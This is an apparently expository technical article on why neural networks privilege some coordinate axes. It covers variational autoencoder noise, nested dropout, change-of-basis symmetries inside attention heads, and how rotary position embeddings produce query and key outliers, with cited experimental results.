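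Noise that is equally strong in all directions can make units specialize only if something else, such as an activation function, distinguishes the units' axes from other directions. Lecomte and colleagues name neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity, which requires features to align with individual units. In a hidden layer without an activation function, Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions couldn't produce that alignment. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, reports that training on noisy data adds three implicit terms to the loss and leads to sparse, specialized units. If that noise is equally strong in all directions, the specialization also depends on something other than the noise.

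### Learned noise in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns how much noise to add to each latent coordinate. For every input, its encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a noise variance σⱼ² for each coordinate, and its decoder reconstructs the input from a noisy sample. A penalty keeps the samples close to a standard Gaussian:

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The term −log σⱼ² in the VAE objective penalizes small variances, so the network can't remove the noise. The noise is independent across coordinates, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that restricting the covariance to be diagonal breaks the rotational symmetry. Without this restriction, the objective is the same for every rotation of the latent space.

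In their example, a linear decoder maps two latent coordinates to three outputs. Its columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3, so noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² on the coordinates adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the expected error. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5. If both variances were fixed at 1, noise would add 53 before and after the rotation, because equal noise has the same effect in either basis.

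If the network instead learns the variances, with their product fixed at 1 to hold the total penalty on precision constant, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5, in the original basis and 2√(30.5 × 22.5), or 52.4, in the rotated one. In the original basis, the network can put most of its precision on the coordinate that matters more. In the rotated basis, both coordinates matter about equally, so giving them different variances reduces the error very little.

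In general, the loss depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the volume that the columns span, and for a given volume, this product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. Perpendicular columns place the latent axes along the decoder's principal directions. In the example, the original columns were not quite perpendicular, and rotating the latent space to make them so lowers the loss from 24.5 to 23.2. For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies to its linear approximation around each input. If two directions have equal strength, the loss doesn't determine how the axes are oriented within their plane.

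To test this, Rolínek and colleagues compared autoencoders with diagonal noise, full-covariance noise or no noise. The table shows the distance between the latent axes and the decoder's principal directions, where 0 means perfect alignment.

| Data | Diagonal noise | Full covariance | No noise | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
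| Images of simple shapes | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |

The full-covariance version is a good control because it keeps the noise and removes only the preference for the native axes. Its alignment was much worse than the diagonal version's on the first three datasets. On handwritten digits, even the diagonal version was far from aligned.

Principal directions may not match meaningful features. Rolínek and colleagues note that a VAE separates directions by the amount of variation along them, which doesn't directly encourage it to separate independent causes. On the images of simple shapes, single coordinates isolated properties of the image better with diagonal noise than with full covariance, scoring 0.33 and 0.12 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

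### Nested dropout

*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) introduced nested dropout, which draws a random number k at each training step and sets every coordinate after the k-th to zero (Bekasov and Murray, 2020, *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*). The first coordinate is therefore always available, and the last rarely is.

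Suppose the data vary along two directions with variances 4 and 1, and the decoder reconstructs the data exactly when it has both coordinates. If the first coordinate follows the direction with variance 4, dropping the second loses a variance of 1. If the axes lie at 45 degrees to these directions, dropping the second loses 2.5. The loss is lowest when the first coordinate follows the direction with the most variance, the second follows the direction with the next most, and so on.

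Rippel and colleagues prove that nested dropout makes the units of a semi-linear autoencoder identifiable and equivalent to principal components. Nested dropout therefore fixes the order of the coordinates, which an L1 penalty or ordinary dropout leaves free. Bao and colleagues obtain the same order by giving each latent coordinate a different amount of weight decay.

### How strong a penalty must be

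Even a very small L1 penalty can align features with the axes if nothing opposes it. A vector of length 1 at a small angle θ from an axis has L1 norm cos θ + sin θ, or about 1 + θ, so the penalty rises linearly as the vector tilts away from the axis. If tilting a feature lowers the task loss by g per radian, alignment remains stable as long as the penalty's coefficient λ is greater than g. If the task loss is a squared error with its minimum already on the axis, g = 0 and any positive λ is enough.

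In the model in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a penalty of strength λ takes a training time of about 1/λ to settle each feature on a single coordinate, so a weaker penalty takes longer. A penalty that is too strong drives all the weights to zero at the start of training, when they are only about 1/√m in size. Between these extremes, the penalty reduces accuracy very little. For example, with λ = 0.01, minimizing (1 − w²)² + λ|w| gives a weight of about 0.999 instead of 1.

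In VAEs, alignment increased with the strength of the penalty. On the images of simple shapes, strengthening the penalty reduced the distance to the principal directions from 1.08 to 0.76.

There is no comparable measurement of the threshold for language models. Cetin and colleagues' penalty had little effect on performance, but the hidden axes were already privileged before they added it. Gao and colleagues' weight limits made more of the network readable but reduced performance far more, and their models also had top-k limits and GELU. A more direct way to measure the threshold would be to train an otherwise standard transformer with an L1 penalty on the residual stream, at several strengths, and check the results with a rotation control.

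## Attention heads as subspaces

An attention head privileges its block of coordinates but no axis inside it, and the formulas for a single head show why. For token i with vector xᵢ, a head computes a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

In a model with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates and 32 heads, each of these vectors typically has 128 entries. Token j gets the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√128, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ. The head then adds W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to the residual stream. Written in terms of the input vectors, the two steps are

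score = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ/√128

output = (W_O W_V) Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ.

The four matrices affect a head's output only through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V. For any invertible A, replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K leaves the first product unchanged. For any invertible B, replacing W_V by BW_V and W_O by W_OB⁻¹ leaves the second unchanged. Softmax doesn't break this invariance because it receives only the scores, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes. A and B can be chosen independently, so coordinate 17 of a head's queries has no connection to coordinate 17 of its values.

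This argument assumes that nothing acts on the queries and keys before the dot product. Rotary position embeddings and query-key normalization both do.

However, the weights can't absorb a rotation that mixes two heads. Suppose two heads each have a single value coordinate. Token 1 has values (p₁, r₁) and token 2 has values (p₂, r₂). If the first head attends only to token 1 and the second only to token 2, their outputs are p₁ and r₂. Rotating the values by 45 degrees across the two heads changes the outputs to 0.71(p₁ − r₁) and 0.71(p₂ + r₂). No later matrix can recover p₁ and r₂ from these outputs.

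Rotations of all 4,096 coordinates have 8,386,560 free parameters (4,096 × 4,095/2). Rotations within 32 heads of 128 coordinates have 260,096 (32 × 128 × 127/2), or about 3% as many. This count applies once to queries and keys together and again to values and outputs together.

The invertible maps within the heads have 524,288 parameters in total on each side, and the two sides together equal 1/64 of the layer's weight count. This matches the formula in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026), where the redundant share falls from 1/2 with one head to 1/(2H) with H heads.

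### Statistics that survive a change of basis

A statistic describes a head's function only if it stays the same when A and B change. The effect of removing the head's output meets this requirement, and so does the length of that output measured after W_O. The length of the 128-number vector before W_O does not, because multiplying W_V by 10 and dividing W_O by 10 makes this vector ten times longer without changing the model's output.

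An invertible change of basis B within a head also leaves linear decoding accuracy unchanged. If a linear classifier with weights w can decode a feature from the head's original values, one with weights B⁻ᵀw can decode it equally well from the transformed values. With a squared penalty on the weights, this equivalence holds only when B is a rotation.

The attention weights themselves don't depend on the basis either. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses them to find "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning. It measures this concentration by kurtosis across sentences rather than coordinates, so the score can't depend on a head's axes.

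A rotation that leaves the model's output the same could completely change the average value of coordinate 17 in a head, its tuning curve, or the inputs that make it largest. One can instead study parts of a head through its query-key and output-value products, which Theus and colleagues treat as the canonical description of a head. For example, the singular vectors of W_OW_V are unique up to sign if its nonzero singular values all differ, and they don't depend on the basis used for the head's value vectors.

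Every invertible change of basis leaves the function the same, but some change how the model trains. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard optimizer keeps two models equivalent after the query matrix of one is multiplied by c and its key matrix is divided by c. For the model ab, Adam's first step with learning rate η from (a, b) = (1, 1) and from (c, 1/c) gives products that differ by η(c + 1/c − 2), or 8.1η for c = 10.

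In a transformer with 123.8 million parameters, Kim rescaled such pairs of matrices at a checkpoint and resumed training. The loss barely changed at first, but final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in the original run. Periodically equalizing the sizes of the paired matrices brought final perplexity within 0.02 of the original. The experiment shows that a head's scale matters for training, but does not show whether the direction of its axes matters too.

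### Shared keys and normalized queries

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, four query heads share each set of keys, so a change to those keys requires the same compensating change in all four query matrices. The value side works the same way, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) counts one free rotation there per key-value head and uses these rotations to find bases that suit low-precision storage.

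Grouping reduces the number of free rotations without privileging any axis. The query heads in a group share a basis, so coordinate 17 refers to the same direction of the shared keys in all four heads, though the coordinate still has no meaning of its own.

Some models use query-key normalization, which divides each query and key by its root-mean-square size, to keep attention scores from growing too large. As with RMSNorm, only rotations of the basis then leave the scores unchanged, apart from an overall rescaling, which the division removes.

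Learned gains can shrink them further. If γ_r is the product of the query gain and the key gain for coordinate r, the score is proportional to

Σ_r γ_r n(q)_r n(k)_r,

where n is the normalization without gains. If all γ_r are equal, any rotation shared by queries and keys preserves this sum. If they all differ in absolute value, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs remain possible, for the same reason as with post-norm gains. Training usually starts with equal gains, so the architecture distinguishes a head's query-key axes only as far as training drives the gains apart. The values don't pass through this normalization, so their basis stays free.

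The table compares these designs for a width of 4,096, without rotary embeddings.

| Design | Free query-key rotations | Free value-output rotations |
|---|---|---|
| One head of size 4,096 | 8,386,560 | 8,386,560 |
| 32 heads of size 128 | 260,096 | 260,096 |
| 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads | 65,024 | 65,024 |
| 32 heads, normalized queries and keys, equal gains | 260,096 | 260,096 |
| 32 heads, normalized queries and keys, all γ_r different | 0 | 260,096 |

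### When two heads can merge

The calculations above show that a change of basis inside a head does not alter the function the layer computes. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, for a single attention layer, two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by such changes and by the order of the heads.

The theorem requires every weight matrix to have full rank and no two heads to have the same query-key product. Almost all possible weights meet both conditions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates these conditions and extends the analysis to position information. Adding sinusoidal position vectors to the input leaves the result unchanged, while rotary embeddings restrict the query-key changes but not the value-output changes.

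*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a simple reason why different heads can't imitate one another. It constructs three-token inputs with an adjustable number t, for which the part of a head's output that varies with t is proportional to

eˢᵗ/(2 + eˢᵗ).

The number s comes from the head's query-key product. Curves with different values of s are linearly independent, so no weighted sum of them cancels for every t. Two heads with the same query-key product follow the same curve, so only the sum of their value-output products affects the result. Moving part of one head's output into the other then leaves the function unchanged.

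Two heads with identical attention weights act like a single head with a larger value space. If each head has size 128, the pair allows 32,640 independent rotations of its values, compared with 16,256 for two heads that attend differently, because the values can also rotate across the boundary between the heads. Trained heads are unlikely to match exactly, but if two of them attend in nearly the same way, the boundary between them has little effect on the function the network computes.

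These theorems cover one layer at a time. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), it is still an open problem whether the function of a deep network with softmax attention determines its weights in this way. The same paper compares a head to a neuron whose output can be transformed by any invertible map, rather than only rescaled.

### Heads as units of analysis

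The architecture separates attention heads into distinct blocks, but this doesn't guarantee that each head has a distinct function. Work on circuits gave early support for treating heads as meaningful units. In a 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues reported that many circuits run mainly through attention heads, and that they had made much less progress understanding MLP layers. Gao and colleagues also found a head with a clear role in a circuit for closing quotation marks, although they trained their model to have sparse weights, which encourages such results.

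In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same heads reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. They trained 26 small transformer designs, with 50 runs each for models of 2 to 8 layers and 5 for a 12-layer GPT-2. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights on a fixed set of prompts. Because attention weights don't depend on the basis inside a head, they could compare heads without aligning coordinates.

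In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average cosine similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell on longer prompts. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and their stability dropped further in deeper models. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in perplexity. Bali and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights.

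The high similarity in early and late layers is weaker evidence for distinct roles than it looks, because heads in those layers also resembled one another most. A head there could match well without having a specific counterpart. Middle-layer heads were the most distinct and the hardest to find again. In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to do relatively more damage, though the correlations were small and noisy.

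Redundancy makes ablation harder to interpret too, because a small effect doesn't prove that a head is unused. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect even though the job is essential. Bali and colleagues also point to earlier findings of backup circuits, which become active only when the main circuit fails.

A single feature can also depend on several heads. Suppose one head attends equally to tokens A and B and writes the average of their values, while a second attends only to B and writes minus half its value. Their sum depends only on A, even though the first head appears to read both tokens and the second appears to read only B. The architecture allows this because the residual stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. A head is a well-defined unit to measure, but a group of heads or a few directions within one head may carry out a given function.

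Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable across runs than the heads. They measured the stream's stability with centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between inputs and ignores rotations, so the stream could score as stable even if its axes were completely arbitrary. The heads' score is on a different scale, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence about whether heads or the stream make better units.

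### Does Adam favor axes inside a head?

In a head without rotary embeddings or query-key normalization, the function, uniform weight decay and Gaussian initialization are all symmetric under rotation, so any preferred axis must come from the optimizer. The loss doesn't change along the free directions, so the gradient has no component along them, but Morrow points out that the updates of more elaborate optimizers can have one. Singh's comparison of rotated heads, described earlier, confirms that Adam's path depends on the basis inside a head. Neither result shows whether the trained axes look different from random ones.

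In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately broke the rotational symmetry of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by adding random biases, redrawn for every batch, to its queries and values. If an optimizer already breaks the symmetry, these biases should help it less. The table gives the lower validation loss of two runs. ECD (energy conserving descent) is an optimizer modeled on frictionless motion.

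| Optimizer | Standard attention | Random biases added |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimizers that at least roughly respect the symmetry improved, and AdamW got worse. This fits the idea that AdamW already has preferred axes in the heads, but there were only two runs per setting. The benefit for ECD also shrank from about 0.49 to 0.03 when the MLP layers used GELU instead of PReLU, a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs.

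The same experiment shows that heads can use a preferred direction if they have one. The query bias averaged 0.5 on every coordinate, so its mean pointed along (1, ..., 1). In models trained with ECD, the keys most aligned with this direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with it, compared with 0.49 without the biases. The most aligned keys often belonged to tokens that begin sentences. This direction is not a coordinate axis, and Silverstein and colleagues did not test the axes.

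*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) describes a head in BERT-base in which a few coordinates determine whether tokens attend to a separator token, and traces them to outliers in the residual stream. An outlier on one stream coordinate adds a multiple of one column of W_Q to the query. If that column pointed in a random direction, its effect would spread over all 64 coordinates of the head. BERT has no rotary embeddings, so they can't explain the concentration on a few coordinates, but Adam could. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a single head and lacks a control in which the head's basis is rotated.

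*Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) finds that coordinates 26 and 58 contribute unusually much to the attention scores in one head of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each head has 64 coordinates, and the usual form of rotary embedding pairs these two, which suggests that the embedding, rather than the optimizer, makes them stand out.

It is therefore plausible that the optimizer privileges individual axes inside heads, but these measurements don't establish it. De Varda and colleagues compared native with rotated axes only in the residual stream. A head's values would be a good place to repeat their test, because neither rotary embeddings nor query-key normalization affects them.

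### Experts and parallel residual streams

Mixture-of-experts layers also divide activations into blocks, but with different symmetries inside them. Such a layer replaces one MLP with many, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Reordering the experts preserves the layer's function if the router's outputs are reordered to match, but moving a hidden unit from one expert to another generally changes the function, because the two experts process different tokens. Unlike the axes within a head, the hidden axes within each expert are already privileged, as in any other MLP layer.

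Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel streams that exchange information through learned mixing weights. Layers read weighted sums of the streams. Applying the same rotation to every stream only rotates these sums, which the layers' weights can undo, but rotating each stream differently generally changes the sums in other ways. For four streams of 4,096 coordinates, the shared rotations have 8,386,560 parameters, compared with 134,209,536 for rotations of all 16,384 coordinates.

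The division into streams can be arbitrary. Suppose the streams are the rows of a matrix H, and a layer reads aᵀH, writes its output back in proportions b and mixes the streams with a matrix M. Replacing H with GH doesn't change what the network computes if a, b and M are replaced with G⁻ᵀa, Gb and GMG⁻¹. With fixed, unrestricted mixing weights, any invertible G works in the middle of the network, so stream 1 is no more natural than a combination of streams 1 and 2. Requiring the entries of M to be nonnegative rules out most of these changes and makes the separate streams more meaningful. The coordinates within the streams can still be rotated as freely as before.

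## Rotary position embeddings

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current language models use, give attention heads information about word order by rotating their queries and keys. This divides each head's query-key space into planes with different rotation speeds, and a change of basis can no longer mix these planes without changing the head's attention scores.

### From position to relative distance

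A model with rotary embeddings first computes a head's queries and keys as usual. It then groups the d coordinates of each vector into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Plane l, counting from 0, turns by

θₗ = b^(−2l/d)

radians per token, where the base b is a fixed number, originally 10,000. With a head size of 128, there are 64 planes. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token and returns to its starting angle about every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens.

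Complex numbers make the effect on the attention score easy to see. Let qₗ and kₗ be the query and key in plane l, each written as one complex number. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the model multiplies qₗ by e^(imθₗ) and kₗ by e^(inθₗ). The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the real part of one number times the complex conjugate (marked *) of the other, so

score = (1/√d) Re Σₗ qₗkₗ* e^(i(m−n)θₗ).

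The positions appear only as the difference m − n. As *HiSA* (2026) points out, the score is a sum of one cosine per plane:

score = (1/√d) Σₗ |qₗ||kₗ| cos((m − n)θₗ − φₗ),

where φₗ is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. If qₗ and kₗ are both 1 in the fastest plane, its term is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. In the slowest plane, the same term is still 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

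### Changes of basis that commute with every rotation

Without rotary embeddings, the query and key matrices can absorb any invertible change of basis. To see what remains, replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by BW_K, and let R(t) be the matrix that turns every plane by t times its frequency. All scores stay the same only if

AᵀR(t)B = R(t)

for every relative position t. Setting t = 0 gives Aᵀ = B⁻¹, and substituting this back gives R(t)B = BR(t). B must therefore commute with every position rotation.

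B is made of blocks, each of which maps one plane j to a plane l. Any real linear map between two planes has the form z → αz + βz* for some complex numbers α and β. For it to commute with the rotations,

αe^(itθⱼ)z + βe^(−itθⱼ)z* = e^(itθₗ)(αz + βz*)

must hold for every z and t. The α terms agree only if the two frequencies are equal, which means that j and l are the same plane. The β terms agree only if one frequency is minus the other, which never happens because all the frequencies are positive. So B can only multiply each plane by its own complex number, which means rotating and rescaling it. The query in that plane turns by the same angle and rescales by the inverse factor.

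Each plane has two free parameters, an angle and a scale, so a head of size 128 has 128 in total, compared with 128² = 16,384 without rotary embeddings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches the same count. Tran and colleagues prove that the query-key side has no other symmetries except reordering heads. Rotations alone account for 64 of the parameters, down from 8,128 without rotary embeddings, and 64 is too few to suppress outliers, according to *GaugeQuant*. Rotary embeddings aren't applied to the values, so they don't restrict the values' basis.

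Unlike the hidden units of an MLP, the planes can't be swapped, because each has its own fixed frequency. Plane 12 rotates at the same speed in every head of every model with the same base and head size. If a model learns its frequencies, as in *AdaRoPE* (2026), two planes can be swapped along with their frequencies, so a plane's number no longer identifies it.

The planes that rotate slowest are less distinct from each other. Over 4,096 tokens, the two slowest planes in a head of size 128 turn by about 27 and 31 degrees, so mixing them would change the attention scores only slightly. The architecture still privileges both planes, but this has little effect at that context length.

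Query-key normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so single planes can no longer be rescaled freely. Each plane can still be rotated if its two axes have the same learned gains, but generally not if their gains differ.

### Amplitude and phase

The natural statistics for a plane are its amplitude and phase, the length and angle of the complex number. A single coordinate mixes the two in a way that depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The separate query and key amplitudes are also arbitrary up to scale, because making a plane's queries ten times longer and its keys ten times shorter leaves the scores unchanged. The function determines only the product |qₗ||kₗ| and the angle φₗ between query and key.

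Yao and colleagues point out that this freedom makes the length of a whole key, and the cosine similarity between two keys, depend on the parameterization. For example, KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys that resemble others, judged by cosine similarity. Two models that compute the same function could therefore discard different keys. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between keys k₁ and k₂ as

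(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over queries. This is the average squared change in the score, up to a constant, when one key replaces the other, and it's the same in every equivalent model.

The phase φₗ determines the distances at which a plane raises the score, and the plane's term is largest when (m − n)θₗ = φₗ. Jonasson (2025) found in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* that heads in the language model Phi-1 with large amplitudes in the fastest plane had a phase of about 1 radian. This plane turns by 1 radian per token, so it favors the previous token.

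These phases would mean little if they varied randomly from token to token. *TriAttention* (2026) measures how consistent queries and keys are before rotation by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio was close to 1 for the vast majority of heads, so most vectors in those heads point in nearly the same direction. However, a single plane with a large, constant value could produce a high ratio, so the ratio doesn't show that every plane has a stable phase.

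The planes are easy to misread in stored activations because some implementations pair neighboring coordinates, while others pair coordinate j with coordinate j + d/2. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) warns that under the second layout, the first and last blocks of coordinates are not the fastest and slowest planes.

### Fast planes for position, slow planes for content

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues measured the average amplitude of queries and keys in each of the 128 planes of Gemma 7B's heads, using ten Shakespeare quotations. The slowest planes had by far the largest amplitudes in every layer, though the model also made some use of fast planes, mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors had no such pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Rescaling that leaves the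 query-key dot products unchanged can't explain the pattern, since it would enlarge the queries only by shrinking the keys, and both were large in the slow planes.

The fast-rotating planes stood out in heads that attend by position. In Gemma's first layer, head 5 attended to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, regardless of the words. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without position encoding can't learn either pattern, essentially because it can't tell repeated tokens apart. With rotary embeddings, a head can attend to the current token by using equal queries and keys, and to the previous token by rotating one of them by one position.

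They suggest that slow planes mainly carry information about content, because their contribution hardly changes with distance. One head attended to the previous token if it was an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. It seemed to use fast planes to detect the apostrophe's position and a slow plane to fall back on the start token. So planes within one head can have different functions, as *Prism* (2026) also reports. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) finds that high and medium frequencies matter more than low ones in heads that attend at fixed distances.

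Models use RoPE frequencies in a similar way across inputs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports nearly the same concentration on slow planes in Llama 2 7B for general instructions and for math problems, which suggests that the weights determine this concentration. In *FASA* (2026), the few planes that dominated each head were also almost the same in Qwen2.5-14B and in a version fine-tuned for much longer contexts. Because the fine-tuned model inherited its weights from the original, this similarity does not establish *FASA*'s conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to RoPE and not a product of training.

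### Large values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, call a coordinate's value massive if its size over all tokens is more than five times the average for its head. They found massive values in queries and keys, at similar coordinates in different heads, but the value vectors had no regular pattern. This concentration appeared in every model they examined that uses rotary embeddings, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use them.

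The value vectors are a useful control because they come from the same normalized residual stream as the queries and keys, and the same optimizer trains their weights. If outlier coordinates in the stream or Adam's separate step sizes were enough to create the pattern, it should appear in the values too, but it doesn't. The control is imperfect because values don't affect the softmax. In models without rotary embeddings, the queries and keys do affect the softmax and still lack the pattern, which suggests that the softmax isn't enough to create it either. But those models also differ in other ways, and Jin and colleagues didn't train two otherwise identical models with and without RoPE.

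The rotation's fixed frequencies make some planes more useful than others, and training then enlarges the weights for those planes, which produces the large values. The rotation itself preserves each plane's amplitude, so it doesn't create the large values directly, and Jin and colleagues saw much the same pattern before and after applying it. Because every head has the same list of frequencies, the large values line up across heads even though the heads have separate weights.

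Jin and colleagues also tested whether models need these massive values by replacing the largest coordinate of each query and key with an average value while a model processed its prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 76.9% to 4.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 81.3% to 15.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Recall of facts about cities fell much less, from 99.4% to 88.2% in Llama. They conclude that massive values matter mainly for using information in the prompt.

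I'm wary of that conclusion. On movie reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 11%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Replacing the smallest entries had almost no effect, but this is a weak control if those entries were already close to the average. A fairer comparison would change other planes by an equally large amount.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that about 1% of the rows of the query matrix produced outliers that were absent from the matrix's input. Setting those rows to their averages raised perplexity from 5.6 to 38.9 in LLaMA 3.2 3B, compared with 7.5 for random rows. Keys gave similar results, but values didn't. However, results in the appendix leave it unclear how much a model depends on these rows. Replacing outlier channels in the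 query, key and value weights of the same model raised perplexity only from 7.83 to 7.92, and with a looser definition of an outlier, replacing random channels had a larger effect.

### Rotary offset features

Jonasson offers an explanation for why the large values favor certain slow planes. A rotary offset feature is a plane whose contribution to the score, calculated from the average query and key, stays below its starting value at every distance up to the context length L. This requires two things. The plane must not complete a full turn, or the contribution would return to where it began:

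θ < 2π/L.

The cosine must also start on the side where it falls with distance, and it must not climb back to its starting value before distance L. This gives a lower limit on the angle from query to key:

φ > π + Lθ/2.

In Phi-1, plane 12 turns by about 117 degrees over the 2,048-token context, so the angle must exceed about 239 degrees. This plane had the largest amplitude in a head that Jonasson studied closely. At short distances it lowered all scores by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. At longer distances it lowered them more, which canceled peaks from faster planes. Without plane 12, the head would have attended to some distant tokens at regular intervals.

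The table shows the results for keys in three models. An outlier is a plane with an average amplitude above 9 in at least one head.

| Model | Planes slow enough to be offset features | Outliers in those planes | Outliers that also meet the angle limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 99% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 100% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 100% | 68% |

Frequency and context length therefore predict fairly well where outliers can occur. The angle limit is less exact, but lowering it by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) raises the last column to at least 94% in all three models. The DeepSeek figures count each key 16 times because 16 query heads share it.

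Offset features may also help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. In the Phi-1 head, only two of more than 800 keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the average query in plane 12, and both belonged to sinks. But *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position did not substantially weaken the sink in any of five models. A slow plane could still contribute, since changing the key's position may barely rotate its component in that plane.

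### Outlier channels in cached keys

When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. Jonasson cites work on compressing this cache that found that some channels, or coordinates, are consistently large in the keys but not in the values.

The coordinates of cached keys depend on whether the model stores them before or after rotation. Suppose that, before rotation, a key is (10, 0) in one plane for every token. If that plane is the fastest, the key's first coordinate becomes 10, 5.4, −4.2 and −9.9 at positions 0 to 3, and its second coordinate is large when the first is small. If the plane is the slowest, the key is still about (9.9, 1.2) after 1,000 tokens. A constant key can therefore look like a steady outlier coordinate in a slow plane and two fluctuating coordinates in a fast one, although its amplitude is 10 in both.

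*VAR-Q* (2026) describes a video generator in which large values moved back and forth between the two coordinates of the fastest-rotating planes. The rotation causes this movement, but the large amplitudes come from the steps that compute the keys. *Block-GTQ* (2026) notes that rotation also leaves the length of the rounding error in each plane unchanged. *PolarQuant* (2025) stores each pair of coordinates as an amplitude and an angle, which suits the plane's rotational symmetry.

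### Leaving some coordinates unrotated

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The unrotated coordinates can mix freely with one another, but not with the rotated planes. If a head of size 128 leaves its 16 slowest planes unrotated, their 32 coordinates allow 32² = 1,024 free parameters, and the other 48 planes allow 96. The total of 1,120 is almost nine times the number for full rotary embeddings. A layer without any position encoding has all 16,384 free parameters.

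Phi-1 rotates 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head. Jonasson's plots of its largest query and key values show two prominent bands, both at the coordinates of one slowly rotating plane. The unrotated coordinates are a better control than the value vectors in one respect, because they contribute to the same attention scores as the rotated ones.

Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch, with a context of 8,000 tokens, to test whether the slowest rotations are needed. The table gives perplexity on two datasets.

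| Position encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Full rotary, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Full rotary, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest 25% of planes unrotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% of planes unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest 75% of planes unrotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Removing the slowest rotations did not hurt performance, which fits the idea that those planes mainly carry content. The improvement over full rotary embeddings is tiny, especially on FlanV2. Models apparently perform just as well without the privilege of their slowest planes, at least at this context length.

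### What the optimizer could add inside a plane

If the two axes inside a plane have equal gains, the choice of axes within that plane does not affect the function. Any preference for particular axes must then come from the optimizer, as in a head without rotary embeddings, and Adam is a plausible source.

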